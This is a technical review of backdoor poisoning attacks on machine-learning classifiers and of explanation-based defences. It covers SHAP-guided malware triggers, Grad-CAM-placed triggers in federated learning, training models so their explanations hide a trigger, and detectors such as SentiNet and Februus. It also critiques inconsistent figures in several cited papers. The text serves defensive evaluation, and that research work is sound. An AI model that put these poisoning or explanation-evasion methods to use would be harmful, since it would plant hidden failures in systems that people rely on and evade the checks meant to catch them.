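Success rose with the share of poisoned samples in the target class's training data, then levelled off once that share reached about 35%. Gayathri and colleagues don't give success rates for smaller shares, so we can't tell how well a less conspicuous attack would have worked. It is also unclear what the 35% is a share of. Taken literally, it would be about 115,000 of the normal rows in v4.2, more than 100 times the number of malicious rows in the whole dataset. If they meant 35% of the malicious rows, it would be about 340 rows, or 0.1% of the dataset. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that the most common poisoning rates were 1% and 5%. They chose 20% as an extreme case.

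The amount of poison affects whether SHAP helped the attacker. Gayathri and colleagues did not try a trigger made of randomly chosen features, so their results can't separate the benefit of the explanations from that of the poison. Pleiter and colleagues tested something close to this on other tabular data. They ranked features by importance scores averaged over five models and tried each numerical feature as the trigger. At a poisoning rate of 3%, even the worst choice gave an ASR near 100% in all but one case.

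At lower poisoning rates, the choice of trigger feature mattered much more, and a poor choice could require at least 20 times as much poison. But the most important features weren't consistently the best triggers. On a synthetic dataset where the features differed only in importance, the more important ones worked better. On a dataset of loans, less important features often worked better for two of the models. If Gayathri and colleagues poisoned close to 35% of the normal rows, SHAP probably made little difference.

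### Whether GAN augmentation weakened the backdoor

Gayathri and colleagues judged the defence by training each classifier with GAN augmentation twice, with and without the poisoned rows, and subtracting the poisoned model's score from the unpoisoned model's. A positive difference is a loss due to the poisoning, and a negative one is a gain. The table gives the ASR and the drops in F-score, with the means added.

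| Data | Classifier | ASR | F-score drop, CGAN | F-score drop, ACGAN | F-score drop, CWGAN-GP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v4.2 | Random forest | 90% | 0.014 | 0.023 | 0.244 |
| v4.2 | XGBoost | 100% | 0.238 | 0.154 | 0.217 |
| v4.2 | LightGBM | 96% | 0.126 | 0.276 | 0.026 |
| v4.2 | SNN-MLP | 82% | −0.289 | 0.252 | 0.044 |
| v4.2 | SNN-1DCNN | 96% | 0.226 | 0.319 | 0.290 |
| v4.2 | TabNet | 92% | 0.243 | 0.255 | 0.322 |
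| v4.2 | **Mean** | 93% | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| v5.2 | Random forest | 90% | 0.135 | 0.101 | 0.008 |
| v5.2 | XGBoost | 100% | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| v5.2 | LightGBM | 96% | 0.001 | 0.186 | 0.022 |
| v5.2 | SNN-MLP | 86% | 0.049 | 0.262 | 0.174 |
| v5.2 | SNN-1DCNN | 97% | −0.030 | 0.192 | 0.067 |
| v5.2 | TabNet | 95% | 0.354 | −0.041 | 0.073 |
| v5.2 | **Mean** | 94% | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.06 |

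Precision hardly changed in 34 of the 36 cases, ranging from a gain of 0.027 to a loss of 0.085. In the other two it fell by about 0.24. Recall changed much more, from a gain of 0.551 to a loss of 0.495, and in nine cases it fell by more than 0.3. The poisoned classifiers therefore often missed more malicious activity, which is plausible if they had trained on altered malicious rows labelled as normal.

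The paper reports only one ASR for each classifier and dataset, although each classifier was trained with three different GANs. It doesn't make clear whether the ASR comes from models trained with GAN augmentation. If it does, the trigger still worked 82% to 100% of the time with the defence in place. Otherwise, the paper gives no ASR for the defended models. Either way, the reported ASRs don't support the claim that the defence considerably reduces the attack.

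The F-score doesn't show how well the backdoor works, because the ordinary test rows don't contain the trigger. LightGBM on v5.2 with the CWGAN-GP had an F-score of 0.772 without poisoning and 0.750 with it. This drop of only 0.022 looks like resistance, but a classifier with an F-score of 0.750 could pass 96 out of 100 triggered malicious rows as normal, or only two.

As with BadNets, a backdoor can work while barely affecting a model's ordinary performance. Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, planted a backdoor in a random forest that classified handwritten digits. With 10% of the training images poisoned, the F-score fell from 0.947 to 0.944 and the attack success rate was 100%. When they gave 20% of the images random wrong labels, without any trigger, the F-score of a logistic regression model fell by 0.07.

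A small drop in F-score suits the attacker because it keeps the backdoor hidden. Gayathri and colleagues acknowledge that an ideal attack leaves performance largely unchanged, yet they also treat small drops as evidence that the defence works. In 20 of the 36 cases, however, the F-score fell by more than 0.1, and an attentive owner would probably notice drops of that size.

The paper is unclear about whether its F-scores came from test rows carrying the trigger. One sentence mentions measuring classification performance with triggers applied to the test data. But elsewhere the paper describes performance on clean data as almost unchanged, and it never gives the share of test rows that carried a trigger. If the F-scores did come from triggered rows, a small drop could mean that the trigger had mostly failed, but the 20 larger drops would still suggest that the backdoor often survived.

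### Which GAN did best

Gayathri and colleagues favour the CWGAN-GP because, they say, it gave the smallest drops. Its mean drop was the smallest on v5.2, but on v4.2 it was 0.19, about twice the CGAN's 0.09.

The −0.289 for SNN-MLP lowers the CGAN's mean drop on v4.2. The text describes this figure as a "significant performance loss", but by the paper's definition it is a gain, from 0.514 to 0.803. The recall figures confirm this, because SNN-MLP's recall was 0.445 without poisoning and can't have fallen by 0.551. It is odd for poisoning to improve a detector this much, but the unpoisoned model might have had a poor training run. Even if the figure were a loss of 0.289, the CGAN's mean drop would be 0.19, the same as the CWGAN-GP's.

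The paper reports another impossible figure, an F-score of 0.916 for SNN-1DCNN with the ACGAN on v4.2, alongside a precision of 0.750 and a recall of 0.647. An F-score can't be higher than the average of precision and recall, so the true one can't have been above 0.70. If the poisoned model's score is right, the reported drop of 0.319 should be at most about 0.10. With that correction, the ACGAN's mean drop would be no more than 0.18, and the CWGAN-GP would have the largest mean drop of the three on v4.2.

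The XGBoost results are suspicious too. On v4.2, all 15 of its scores with the three GANs are identical to its scores with three other ways of adding data, which looks like a copying error. On v5.2, all nine of its reported scores are the same to the last digit before and after poisoning. The paper gives a single figure for each combination and doesn't report how much the scores vary over repeated runs. With fewer than 1,000 malicious rows in each dataset, chance alone could change the ranking of the GANs.

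### Why synthetic rows might not help

Gayathri and colleagues argue that GAN augmentation resists the backdoor because the synthetic rows have already moved the boundary between classes. That could make a model somewhat harder to poison, but it is a weak reason to expect the backdoor to disappear. The synthetic rows belong to the malicious class, so they don't dilute the poisoned rows in the normal class. They also don't weaken the association between the trigger and the "normal" label unless some of them happen to contain the trigger. A defender would already need to know the trigger to add such rows deliberately.

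The GANs also seem to have been trained on the original, unpoisoned data. A defender with a known clean copy of that data could train the classifier on it directly. The augmentation step gives an insider another place to tamper. *Augmentation Backdoors* (2022) showed that a backdoor can be hidden in the weights of a GAN used for augmentation. Gayathri and colleagues also claim that fine-tuning on trusted clean data greatly weakens the backdoor, but their tables include no such experiment.

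If the ASR figures are roughly right, the results still show that someone who can only edit training data can design a trigger on an XGBoost surrogate that also works on three different neural networks. A company's tool for catching malicious employees could therefore be vulnerable to an employee who prepares its data. The study has no bearing on whether adversarial training in the usual sense removes backdoors, and its attack would need considerable changes to work on images, where a fixed feature such as one pixel has little meaning by itself.

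Pleiter and colleagues tested a defence directly on tabular data. They planted a backdoor in a neural network that predicts forest types, then applied fine-pruning, which switches off the neurons that respond least to clean data and retrains the rest. The ASR fell from 99.7% to 4.2%, while clean accuracy fell from 95.4% to 92.1%. But in *CatBack*, Tajalli, Koffas and Picek (2025) describe a later attack on tabular data against which fine-pruning failed in more than 75% of the results.

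## Controlled experiments: explanations used to place the trigger

In *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*, Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2021) used their earlier SHAP-guided attack against classifiers that label files as harmless or malicious. Security companies often train these classifiers on files from many outside contributors. An attacker can submit files but doesn't control the labels, so the poisoning has to be clean-label.

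Nguyen, Lai and colleagues (2023) describe the method in *XRAND*. The attacker computes SHAP values for many files and adds them up for each feature, keeping the signs. The trigger consists of the features with the largest totals in favour of "harmless", set to values that already occur in the data. The attacker writes these values into harmless files and submits them. The company correctly labels the files as harmless, and the classifier learns to associate the combination with harmless files. Later, the attacker writes the same values into malware.

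Severi and colleagues tested the attack on Windows programs, PDFs and Android apps, and built a tool that adds the trigger to a Windows program without breaking it. Nadeem, Vos and colleagues (2022) report in *SoK: Explainable Machine Learning for Computer Security Applications* that the SHAP triggers succeeded up to three times as often as triggers from a greedy search without explanations. Explanations help the attacker because a file may have thousands of features, and only a few can be changed without breaking the file or attracting attention.

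The method doesn't carry over directly to images because a pixel, unlike a feature such as file size, doesn't mean the same thing in every input. The same pixel may show sky in one photograph and a wheel in another. Attackers of image classifiers therefore look for regions instead of single features, and may choose a different region in each image.

### Why the location might matter

A trigger may work better on the region that a heatmap marks as important. It covers some of the evidence for the correct label there, leaving less evidence to counteract it, and changes to that region are likely to affect the output most.

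The trigger's location may matter little. A convolutional network applies each filter across the whole image, so a filter that detects a small square can find it almost anywhere. BadNets worked well without a heatmap, because the network learned during training to detect the yellow square. A trigger in the middle of an object may even be harder to learn, as a white square on a white digit would be.

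These objections are weaker if the network can't learn new filters. In transfer learning, developers take a trained network, freeze the layers that turn images into features (the feature extractor), and train only the last layers on their own task. If the frozen layers produce nearly the same features with and without a yellow square, the last layers have nothing to associate with the target label. The attacker then needs a trigger made of features that the extractor already detects and that outweigh the features of the object in the picture.

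### The focused attack

Arazzi, Nocera and colleagues (2024), in *Let's Focus*, designed an attack on federated transfer learning, in which a server trains a feature extractor on public images and freezes it. Participants, which could be hospitals, then train the classification layers on their private images, and the server combines their updates. The attacker controls some participants and so has the public images, the shared model and its gradients.

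The attacker takes images from outside the target class and computes a Grad-CAM heatmap for each, scaled from 0 to 1. In every image, the area where the heatmap exceeds a threshold becomes the site of the trigger, and the attacker fills it with random noise. An optimisation procedure then gradually changes the noise to minimise

1 − cos(g₁, g₂)

Here g₁ is the gradient that the altered images would produce in training if they had the target label, and g₂ is the gradient from real images of the target class. The cosine is 1 when the two gradients point in the same direction, meaning the altered images would change the weights in much the same way as real ones. The filled area therefore comes to contain features of the target class. The attacker adds the resulting images to the training data with the target label, and makes new ones in the same way to attack the finished model.

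With three of ten participants malicious, the attack success rate was 91.1% on CIFAR-10, 73.3% on CINIC-10 (a larger dataset with the same classes), 72.1% on photographs of house numbers (SVHN) and 86.5% on German traffic signs (GTSRB). It averaged about 81%, and clean accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. Three ordinary triggers in fixed positions had success rates of only 4% to 19%.

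In the journal version, Arazzi, Koffas and colleagues (2026) report an average success rate of about 77% on the same four datasets, with one malicious participant in ten, who poisoned 1% of their own images. On three sets of medical images, the success rate ranged from 77% to 97%. However, every attack that appears in both versions has the same clean accuracies to the last digit, although the proportion of malicious participants differs. Separate training runs would almost never agree so closely, so the journal version probably reuses some of the earlier figures.

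### Separating placement from content

The focused attack changes both where the trigger is and what it contains. To separate the two effects, Arazzi and colleagues optimised a square patch in the same way but put it in a corner. In another test, they kept the corner patch but also covered the Grad-CAM region with noise, which removes evidence for the correct label without putting the trigger there. The table gives the success rates, with the means added.

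| Trigger | CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10 | SVHN | GTSRB | **Mean** |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corner patch | 32.3% | 22.3% | 7.8% | 18.9% | 20% |
| Corner patch, with noise over the Grad-CAM region | 40.0% | 26.7% | 23.4% | 33.3% | 31% |
| Trigger in the Grad-CAM region | 91.1% | 73.3% | 72.1% | 86.5% | 81% |

Target-class content in a corner of the image was not enough by itself. Covering the object with noise raised the attack's success rate by about 10 percentage points, and moving the trigger onto the object raised it by another 50. At first sight, placement accounts for most of the attack's success.

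But the comparison doesn't isolate placement, because the triggers also differ in size and shape. The corner patch is a square at fixed coordinates, while the Grad-CAM region follows the object. Raising the heatmap threshold to 0.8 or 0.9, which shrinks the region, lowered the success rate. The paper's explanation is that a small region can't hold enough target-class features or cover enough of the object. Some of the 50 points may therefore come from a larger trigger.

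The experiment also doesn't show that the attacker needs Grad-CAM. In a dataset of cropped traffic signs, the sign fills most of the picture, so anyone can see where it is. A patch of the same size in the middle of every image would have been a useful comparison. So would a plain coloured patch in the Grad-CAM region, which would show how much the location adds when the trigger has no target-class content.

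A more basic problem is that the trigger might work without a backdoor. If an attacker covers a stop sign with the features of a speed-limit sign, even an untampered network may classify it as a speed-limit sign. As in the CERT study, the results don't include a control test of the triggered images on an unpoisoned network. Arazzi and colleagues acknowledge the related problem that a very strong alteration can make the attack resemble ordinary targeted poisoning.

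Some of their other results suggest that the poison may contribute little to the attack's success. With a single attacker, increasing the number of participants from 10 to 100 lowered the success rate by at most 5 points. When the malicious participants left after 10 rounds of training and the others continued for 10 more, the success rate fell by about 5% on average. The authors attribute this persistence to the frozen extractor. That is possible, but the results would be much the same if the triggered images also fooled an unpoisoned network.

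The focused trigger is also much easier to see than a small patch. On LPIPS, a measure of how different two images look to people, altered CIFAR-10 images scored 0.135, compared with 0.0015 for a plain square. A version that penalises visible changes and starts from the original pixels scored 0.029, still about 20 times the square's score, and succeeded 82.2% of the time. Visibility may not matter to a participant in federated learning, whose training images nobody else sees, but it would make a labeller or data engineer more likely to be caught if colleagues review the images.

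### A larger trigger or more poison

An attacker who doesn't want to compute heatmaps can try a larger trigger or poison more images. In a separate 2023 study, Abad and colleagues tested how much these choices matter by training about 11,000 backdoored networks. The triggers were white, black or green squares, 4%, 6% or 8% as wide as the image, placed in the middle or in one of the corners. The poisoning rate ranged from 0.5% to 2%. They used networks already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and froze most of the layers, so the setting is fairly close to that of the focused attack.

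No position was best everywhere. On MNIST digits and CIFAR-10, squares smaller than 8% worked about equally well in all the corners and worse in the middle, where the object usually is. In the middle, these smaller squares had a success rate of around 10% for three of the four networks. A network unaffected by the trigger would score about the same, because the success rate includes the tenth of test images that already belong to the target class. At a size of 8%, the position made no noticeable difference on these datasets.

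TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, gave the opposite result. Squares in the middle worked, while those in the corners mostly scored close to 0%, although a large green one reached up to 40%. Abad and colleagues suggest that the difference is related to how the datasets frame their objects. Always putting the trigger on the object would have helped the attack on TinyImageNet, but with small squares it would have hurt the attack on the other two datasets.

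Trigger size had a larger effect than the poisoning rate. In one setting with 1% poisoning, enlarging the square's side from 6% to 8% of the image's width raised the attack's success rate on a ResNet from 40% to more than 90%. With large squares, the poisoning rate had little effect. An 8% square covers only 0.64% of the image, less than the 3 × 3 checkerboard that Gao and colleagues used on CIFAR-10. An attacker could therefore often make the trigger large enough to be more effective while still covering little of the image.

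Adding more poison also lowered clean accuracy only slightly, usually by less than one percentage point and by about two in the worst case. But raising the poisoning rate from 0.5% to 2% on CIFAR-10 means altering 1,000 images instead of 250, which gives a reviewer four times as many chances to notice one.

Plain squares worked surprisingly well here, given that they failed in federated transfer learning. The extractors probably explain part of the difference. ImageNet is large and varied, so a network trained on it is likely to have some feature that responds to a coloured square. Arazzi and colleagues trained their extractors for only 10 passes over half of each dataset. Their attackers also had to compete with the updates of honest participants.

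Abad and colleagues also left more than the last layer trainable in three of their four networks, because they didn't freeze the batch-normalisation layers, which rescale features inside the network. The fourth, AlexNet, has no such layers. When they froze all of AlexNet except the last layer, the backdoor's success rate was close to 0%, and the backdoor began to work only after they unfroze more layers. They suspect that AlexNet's use of dropout plays a role but aren't sure. The result fits the idea that simple triggers fail when the extractor is completely frozen, but one network is weak evidence.

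If the network can learn new features, Grad-CAM placement probably adds little for most attackers, because a plain square of modest size already succeeds nearly every time. It could add more if the attacker can alter only a few images or can't influence the feature extractor. This resembles what Pleiter and colleagues found on tabular data, where the choice of trigger feature mattered mainly at low poisoning rates. A proper test on images would put the same trigger in the Grad-CAM region, the middle and a random place, while keeping its size and the poisoning rate constant.

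### Swapped pixels and radio signals

In *XSUB*, Vu, Lai and Nguyen (2024) used SHAP to attack images by changing as little as one pixel. For each class, they chose as the "golden" image the one containing the pixel with the highest SHAP value. To attack an image from another class, they replaced its most important pixels with those of the golden image, and could multiply the pixel values to strengthen the attack. Changing one pixel in a CIFAR-10 image fooled the network 10.3% of the time without amplification and up to 79.6% with it. The most successful setting multiplied one of the pixel's values by 100, which would normally put it far outside the range an image file can store. The one-pixel attack may therefore work only for someone who can feed numbers directly into the network.

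This attack does not require poisoning, but Vu and colleagues also tried a backdoor version in which they altered 10% of the training images. This version has no target class, because any wrong answer counts as a success. On CIFAR-10 it succeeded 75.5% of the time, about four points less than when the same change was made to images given to an untampered network. Clean accuracy also fell from 82% to 74%, so an attacker would have done better not to poison the data. A trigger chosen with an explanation method can therefore succeed without any backdoor, which is why the missing control in the focused attack matters.

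A study of radio signals offers some evidence that guidance helps most in difficult conditions. Salmi and Bogucka (2026), in *On the Vulnerability of Deep Automatic Modulation Classifiers to Explainable Backdoor Threats*, attacked networks that identify how a signal encodes data. They divided each signal into short time windows, used SHAP to find the most influential one, and put a trigger resembling the target class there. When the noise was about 40 times as powerful as the signal, the attack succeeded 68.7% of the time, compared with 22.7% for an attack that places its trigger at random and 41.4% for a third attack. With a clear signal, the figures were 80.3%, 73.6% and 80.5%, so SHAP guidance no longer gave an advantage over the third attack. The three attacks also used different trigger patterns, so the gain in noisy signals might not come from placement.

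### Randomising the explanations

If explanations help attackers, a company could withhold them or make them less precise. XRand, a defence proposed by Nguyen and colleagues, reduces the precision of the SHAP explanations that an online malware classifier returns with every answer. The attacker is an outside user who collects these explanations, works out which features matter most overall, and submits poisoned files for training.

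XRand randomly swaps some of the k most important features in the overall ranking with features from the next τ places. Each top feature keeps its place with probability

e^β / (e^β + τ − 1)

With τ = 50, the probability is about 53% for β = 4 and 5% for β = 1. The permitted β depends on a privacy budget, ε, which limits how much the published ranking can reveal about the true one. A smaller ε means more swapping. The method favours swaps that do the least damage to the explanations, then adjusts each individual explanation to fit the altered ranking. It performs the swaps once and keeps them, so the attacker can't average out the randomness by asking again.

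With 1% of the training data poisoned, XRand reduced the attack's success rate against a classifier made of decision trees from 77.8% to 10.2% at ε = 1. Against a neural network, the rate fell to 5.3% at ε = 10. The explanations remained useful by the paper's measure, which is how much the prediction changes when the features marked as most important are erased. In one example, fewer than 10 of 2,351 SHAP values changed noticeably.

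These results are also good evidence that guidance matters for malware. When the attacker kept the method, the amount of poison and the number of trigger features the same but chose the features from a scrambled ranking, the attack lost most of its success. The image experiments have no comparison this well controlled.

An insider can usually avoid XRand because it protects only the explanations that the company gives to users. Someone with the training data can train a surrogate and run SHAP on it privately, as the attacker in the CERT study does. A participant in federated transfer learning has the shared model and can compute accurate Grad-CAM maps on their own machine. Restricting access to the data and the model would do more to stop insiders, but they may need both for their work.

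Randomisation may also protect images less well than files, even against outsiders. Vu and colleagues point out that neighbouring features in images are correlated, so one feature can reveal the importance of another. If XRand hid the ten most important pixels of a stop sign, an attacker could probably still tell from the surrounding pixels where to put the trigger.

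## Controlled experiments: explanations used to find the trigger

Defenders can use the same explanations as attackers, but they need an image that contains the trigger, because a backdoor normally has no effect on other images. The main defences of this kind therefore check incoming images while the classifier is in use.

### Why a patch trigger stands out

When a backdoored network labels a stop sign "speed limit", the octagon and the lettering count against that label, and almost all the evidence for it comes from the yellow square. The Grad-CAM heatmap should therefore be brightest around the square. A method that measures influence should find a patch that can override the rest of almost any photograph.

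A heatmap doesn't always highlight the trigger. *What Do You See?* (Lin, Lee and Celik, 2020) gives an example in which a yellow square in the corner makes a network label a harvester as a tench, a kind of fish. The square is obvious to the eye, but the heatmap highlights the hay. Using heatmaps to find triggers also assumes that the trigger is small and in one place, but some triggers blend a pattern into the whole image or warp it.

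### SentiNet: testing the highlighted region on other images

Ordinary photographs have influential regions too, so a bright spot on a heatmap is weak evidence of a trigger. Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino (2018), in *SentiNet*, therefore built a detector that also checks what the region does to other images. For each incoming image, it works in four steps:

1. It divides the image into segments, runs the network on each one, and keeps the two most confident labels other than the one the network gave the whole image. For a stop sign with a flower stuck on it, one of these might be "stop sign".
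2. It computes a Grad-CAM heatmap for the network's answer and cuts out everything above 15% of the maximum. It then makes heatmaps for the other two labels and subtracts any overlap, which should remove the sign and leave the flower.
3. It pastes the region onto 100 clean images and counts how many now get the suspicious label. It also pastes the same shape filled with random noise and records the network's average confidence.
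4. It compares the two numbers with those that clean images produce, and flags outliers.

The noise serves as a control, because any large object can change a label by covering what was underneath. If that is the cause, a noisy patch of the same shape should also confuse the network. A small trigger changes most labels when pasted, while noise in its place has little effect. SentiNet sets its decision boundary using only clean images, so the defender needs no examples of attacks.

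On a face recognition network whose weights attackers had modified, SentiNet flagged 365 of the 368 images on which the trigger worked, and only one of 400 clean images. It did worse on a traffic sign detector that Gu and colleagues had backdoored with a yellow flower, flagging 114 of 134 successful attacks (85%) and 19 of 145 clean signs (13%). Chou and colleagues attribute this to that network's coarser heatmaps, which include parts of the sign as well as the flower.

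A false alarm rate of 13% would be hard to manage. If one sign in 1,000 carried a working trigger, fewer than 1% of the alarms would be real.

SentiNet also flagged 333 of 338 adversarial patches that had fooled a network nobody had tampered with. This is useful for protecting a car, but it means an alarm doesn't prove that anyone planted a backdoor. An investigator could paste the suspicious region onto other images and test them on a separately trained network. If the region fools that network too, a backdoor is a less likely explanation.

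The method has trouble with large triggers, which can cause errors just by covering parts of the image. Chou and colleagues also expect it to have trouble with scattered triggers and triggers made for a single image. They estimate a delay of about 2.5 seconds per image, which is acceptable for face recognition but too long for driving.

### Februus: removing the region and repairing the image

*Februus* (Doan, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2019) removes the most influential region from every image, fills the hole, and passes the result to the network. It doesn't first check whether the image contains a trigger, because a self-driving car can't reject a suspicious image of a road sign and wait for a better one.

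Februus scales the Grad-CAM heatmap from 0 to 1 and puts a grey box over everything above a threshold. The defender sets the threshold in advance, removing as much as possible while keeping the loss of accuracy on trusted images below 2%. Leaving the box in place would reduce accuracy by up to 10%, so a GAN fills in what was probably there. The GAN trains on clean, unlabelled images with random areas masked out. One discriminator evaluates the whole picture and another evaluates the repaired area. Unlike GAN augmentation, this method does not change the classifier's training data.

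Doan and colleagues planted backdoors in four networks by poisoning 10% of the training data. Without Februus, the attack success rate was 100% in every case.

| Dataset | ASR with Februus | Clean accuracy without Februus | Clean accuracy with Februus |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25% | 90.8% | 90.2% |
| German traffic signs | 0.00% | 96.8% | 95.1% |
| Belgian traffic signs | 0.12% | 97.0% | 95.6% |
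| Faces | 0.00% | 91.9% | 91.8% |

The networks also classified triggered images, once repaired, correctly about as often as clean ones, so the car would usually recognise the stop sign. The process took between 6 and 30 milliseconds per image. Doan and colleagues report that SentiNet took 23.3 seconds on the same task, far more than SentiNet's designers estimated.

Februus was less effective against a trigger that works only on certain people's faces, probably because the network has to recognise the face as well as the trigger, which makes the trigger less dominant on the heatmap. Februus reduced the attack's success rate from 98% to 15%, and removing more of the image would have lowered accuracy further. When the trigger was a Post-it covering a quarter of a traffic sign image, the attack succeeded only 1.9% of the time, but accuracy on the repaired images dropped to 80.6% because the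 GAN had to fill in so much of the image.

Doan and colleagues give the attacker full control of the classifier's training but assume that the attacker can't tamper with the training of the repair module. This assumption fits a company that downloads a model from strangers. An insider may work on both the classifier and the repair module, so someone else should train and store the module's GAN.

### How much of the trigger explanations find

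Februus works only if it removes enough of the trigger. Lin and colleagues tested whether seven explanation methods could locate the trigger well enough, using 36 backdoored networks trained on ImageNet. They knew exactly where each trigger was. They drew a box around the area each method highlighted, restored the original pixels inside it, and checked whether the network again gave the correct label.

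The results varied greatly between networks. With Grad-CAM, the correct label returned more than 88% of the time on average for ResNet-50. For VGG-16, an older design, the average was under 40% across the six networks with a single target class, and only 13% for one whose trigger was a medium-sized square in the corner. Grad-CAM had highlighted only a small area inside the trigger. In some cases, a few leftover trigger pixels were enough for the network to still give the wrong label.

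Lin and colleagues see this as a problem for SentiNet and Februus. Their concern is reasonable, but Februus reduced the attack success rate to zero in tests on a face network that was also a VGG-16. Februus probably leaves little of the trigger behind because it removes as large an area as it can while keeping the network accurate.

The best method by this measure was LIME, which hides random parts of an image and fits a simple model to the changes in output. It came first on 14 of the 18 networks with several target classes, often with a score of 100%. Lin and colleagues conclude that it uncovers the entire trigger region, but boxes that are too big score better than they should on their test. A box around the whole picture would score 100% by restoring the whole original. In some of LIME's perfect scores, the overlap between box and trigger (their shared area divided by their combined area)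 was only about 0.18, so the box was probably more than five times the size of the trigger. A real defender would have to repair all that extra area without the original pixels.

### Medical images

Doctors may see a heatmap alongside a network's diagnosis, which gives them a chance to notice a trigger. Nwadike, Miyawaki and colleagues (2021), in *Explainability Matters*, tested this idea on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays labelled for 14 diseases. They added black squares of 1 to 16 pixels to 40% of the training images, an unusually high poisoning rate. Even a single pixel achieved 100% success at the best point in training. A control with clean data still scored 57% at the lower of two confidence thresholds, so part of the apparent success at that threshold may not come from the backdoor.

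Nwadike and colleagues' evidence on explanations is much thinner, consisting of heatmaps for one X-ray at three stages of training. When they added the trigger, the hot area moved from the lungs to the breastbone, where the trigger was. Grad-CAM located the trigger more precisely when they applied the method to a middle layer instead of the last one, probably because earlier layers detect simple features such as small black squares. One X-ray isn't enough to tell how often this works. A doctor also wouldn't have the trigger-free heatmap to compare against, and they didn't study triggers placed where a doctor would expect to see disease.

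Nikulins, Poļaka and Sudars (2026), in *Evaluating Binary, Perlin Noise, and Physical Mark Backdoor Attacks*, compared three triggers. On brain scans, one trigger raised every completely black background pixel from 0 to 1, and another shifted pixels along a smooth random pattern, much like a warp. They applied each to 10% of the data, choosing scans without tumours and labelling them "tumour". On skin photographs, the trigger was a doctor's pen mark. They took 335 photographs that already had pen marks, 294 of them benign, and put them all in the malignant class, where they made up 10% of the images. The success rates were 100% for the background trigger and 96% for the other two.

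They examined a ResNet-50 with three explanation methods: a basic saliency map, which scores each pixel by how strongly the output responds to it; Input×Gradient, which multiplies that response by the pixel's value; and Guided Grad-CAM, a sharper version of Grad-CAM. All three highlighted the pen marks. In the example shown for the background trigger, only the saliency map highlighted the background, while the other two highlighted parts of the brain.

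The saliency map also partly highlighted the background of a scan that had no trigger. Nikulins and colleagues take this as a sign that the network was checking for one. If they are right, explanations could expose some backdoors before anyone uses them. But an ordinary network might also respond to background pixels, so the map needs to be compared with an untampered network's map of the same scan.

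They computed deletion and insertion curves for 25 images per trigger. For a deletion curve, they started with the full image and removed the 250 pixels the map ranked most important, then the next 250, and so on, while recording the network's confidence. If the map correctly identifies a small trigger, confidence in the false label should collapse early. For an insertion curve, they started with a blank or noisy image and added the pixels back in the same order, so confidence should rise early.

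For the background trigger, the saliency map's deletion curve fell late and its insertion curve rose gradually. These curves are consistent with a correct map, because the trigger covers the entire background and much of it remains after the first few thousand pixels are deleted. For the shifted pixels, the curves were too erratic to show much, perhaps because the trigger and the real features of the brain occupy the same places.

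The curves for pen marks have a more basic flaw. Nikulins and colleagues deleted pixels by turning them white, but the network classified a completely white image as malignant with 100% confidence. Deleting enough of any photograph would therefore bring back the false label. They also chose the replacement for deleted pixels that gave the best results, which may make the methods look better than they are. They conclude that explanations detect the background trigger more easily than the others, but this fits poorly with their own heatmaps, where two of the three methods missed it and all three found the pen marks.

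### When the explanation itself is unreliable

Chou and colleagues tested SentiNet against attackers who try to keep a trigger off the heatmap, and found that adversarial patches both fooled the network and avoided the heatmap only about 10% of the time. Doan and colleagues tested Februus against such attackers too, and found that networks trained to evade Grad-CAM became less accurate and responded less to the trigger. However, attackers can also train a model so that its explanations look ordinary on triggered images. *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning* (Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger, 2022) reports that this cut the accuracy of a detector based on SentiNet's measurements from at least 97% to at most 66.4%, where guessing would score 50%.

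Kadir, Addluri and Sonntag (2024), in *Revealing Vulnerabilities of Neural Networks in Parameter Learning*, offer a defence that needs no retraining and no knowledge of the trigger. It changes the network's batch-normalisation layers, which turn each feature value z into

γ × (z − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β

Here μ and σ² are the feature's mean and variance, saved during training, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The network learns the scale γ and the shift β. When Kadir and colleagues compared clean networks with tampered versions, they found that the other weights had changed relatively little, and that γ and β helped to carry the attack. Their defence drops both, and replaces the saved mean and variance with those of the batch of images that the network is currently classifying:

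(z − μ_batch) / √(σ²_batch + ε)

They tested it on CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs, against attacks that changed the explanation, the prediction or both. They report that the defence cut the attack success rate by about 99%, and the error between the model's explanations and those of an untampered model by 91%. The 99% figure holds for Grad-CAM and a related method, where the success rate averaged 0.5% with the defence in place. It is too favourable for models tampered with to deceive a simple gradient map. In one of those cases, the trigger still worked 57% of the time, and accuracy on triggered images was only 25%. Across all 18 cases with a success rate, the average was about 5%.

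The defence assumes that the network has batch-normalisation layers and that it classifies several images at once, preferably more than five. All the attacks in the study fine-tuned a clean network. The results may not carry over to a network trained on poisoned data from the start, since the backdoor could then be in any of the weights.

Kadir and colleagues ran only limited tests of attackers who know about the defence. In one variant the attacker left the batch-normalisation parameters alone, and in the other the attacker used the defence's own normalisation while tampering. Both variants reduced clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 91% to about 12%, barely better than guessing, so any routine check would have exposed them. A more patient attacker might do better. Networks built without batch normalisation remained fully vulnerable, and Kadir and colleagues leave defending them to future work.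 An insider could exploit this gap, because the person who writes the training code may also choose the network's design.

Another option is to compare several explanation methods. Noppel and colleagues found that a model trained to deceive one method mostly failed to deceive the others, although an attacker might be able to target several together. A majority vote would be a poor way to combine them, because it would have missed the trigger in the brain scan example, where two of the methods missed it. It makes more sense to measure how much the methods disagree on a trusted network first, and then treat strong disagreement as a reason to look closer.

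A defender can also test an explanation against the network's behaviour. If the heatmap attributes the label "speed limit" to the octagon, covering the octagon should change the label. If the label stays, something outside the highlighted area is supporting it. *When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (2026), a study of language models that classify text, uses a similar check. It tests whether the words that a model quotes as evidence support its label on their own, and whether the label stays the same across different parts of the text. For images, a failed check is a warning that the heatmap may be wrong, but it isn't proof, because a trigger spread across the image can still work when any one region is covered.

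The auditor should run all these comparisons on a separate copy of the explanation software, not one that the suspected insider maintains. This takes little money or effort, since Nikulins and colleagues used Captum, a free public library in which a method takes two lines of code. The auditor should take the weights directly from the system in use, because the insider could supply a clean copy that would pass every test. The auditor should also choose the clean images and the noise pattern for a SentiNet-style test after training has finished, so that nobody can prepare the model for them.

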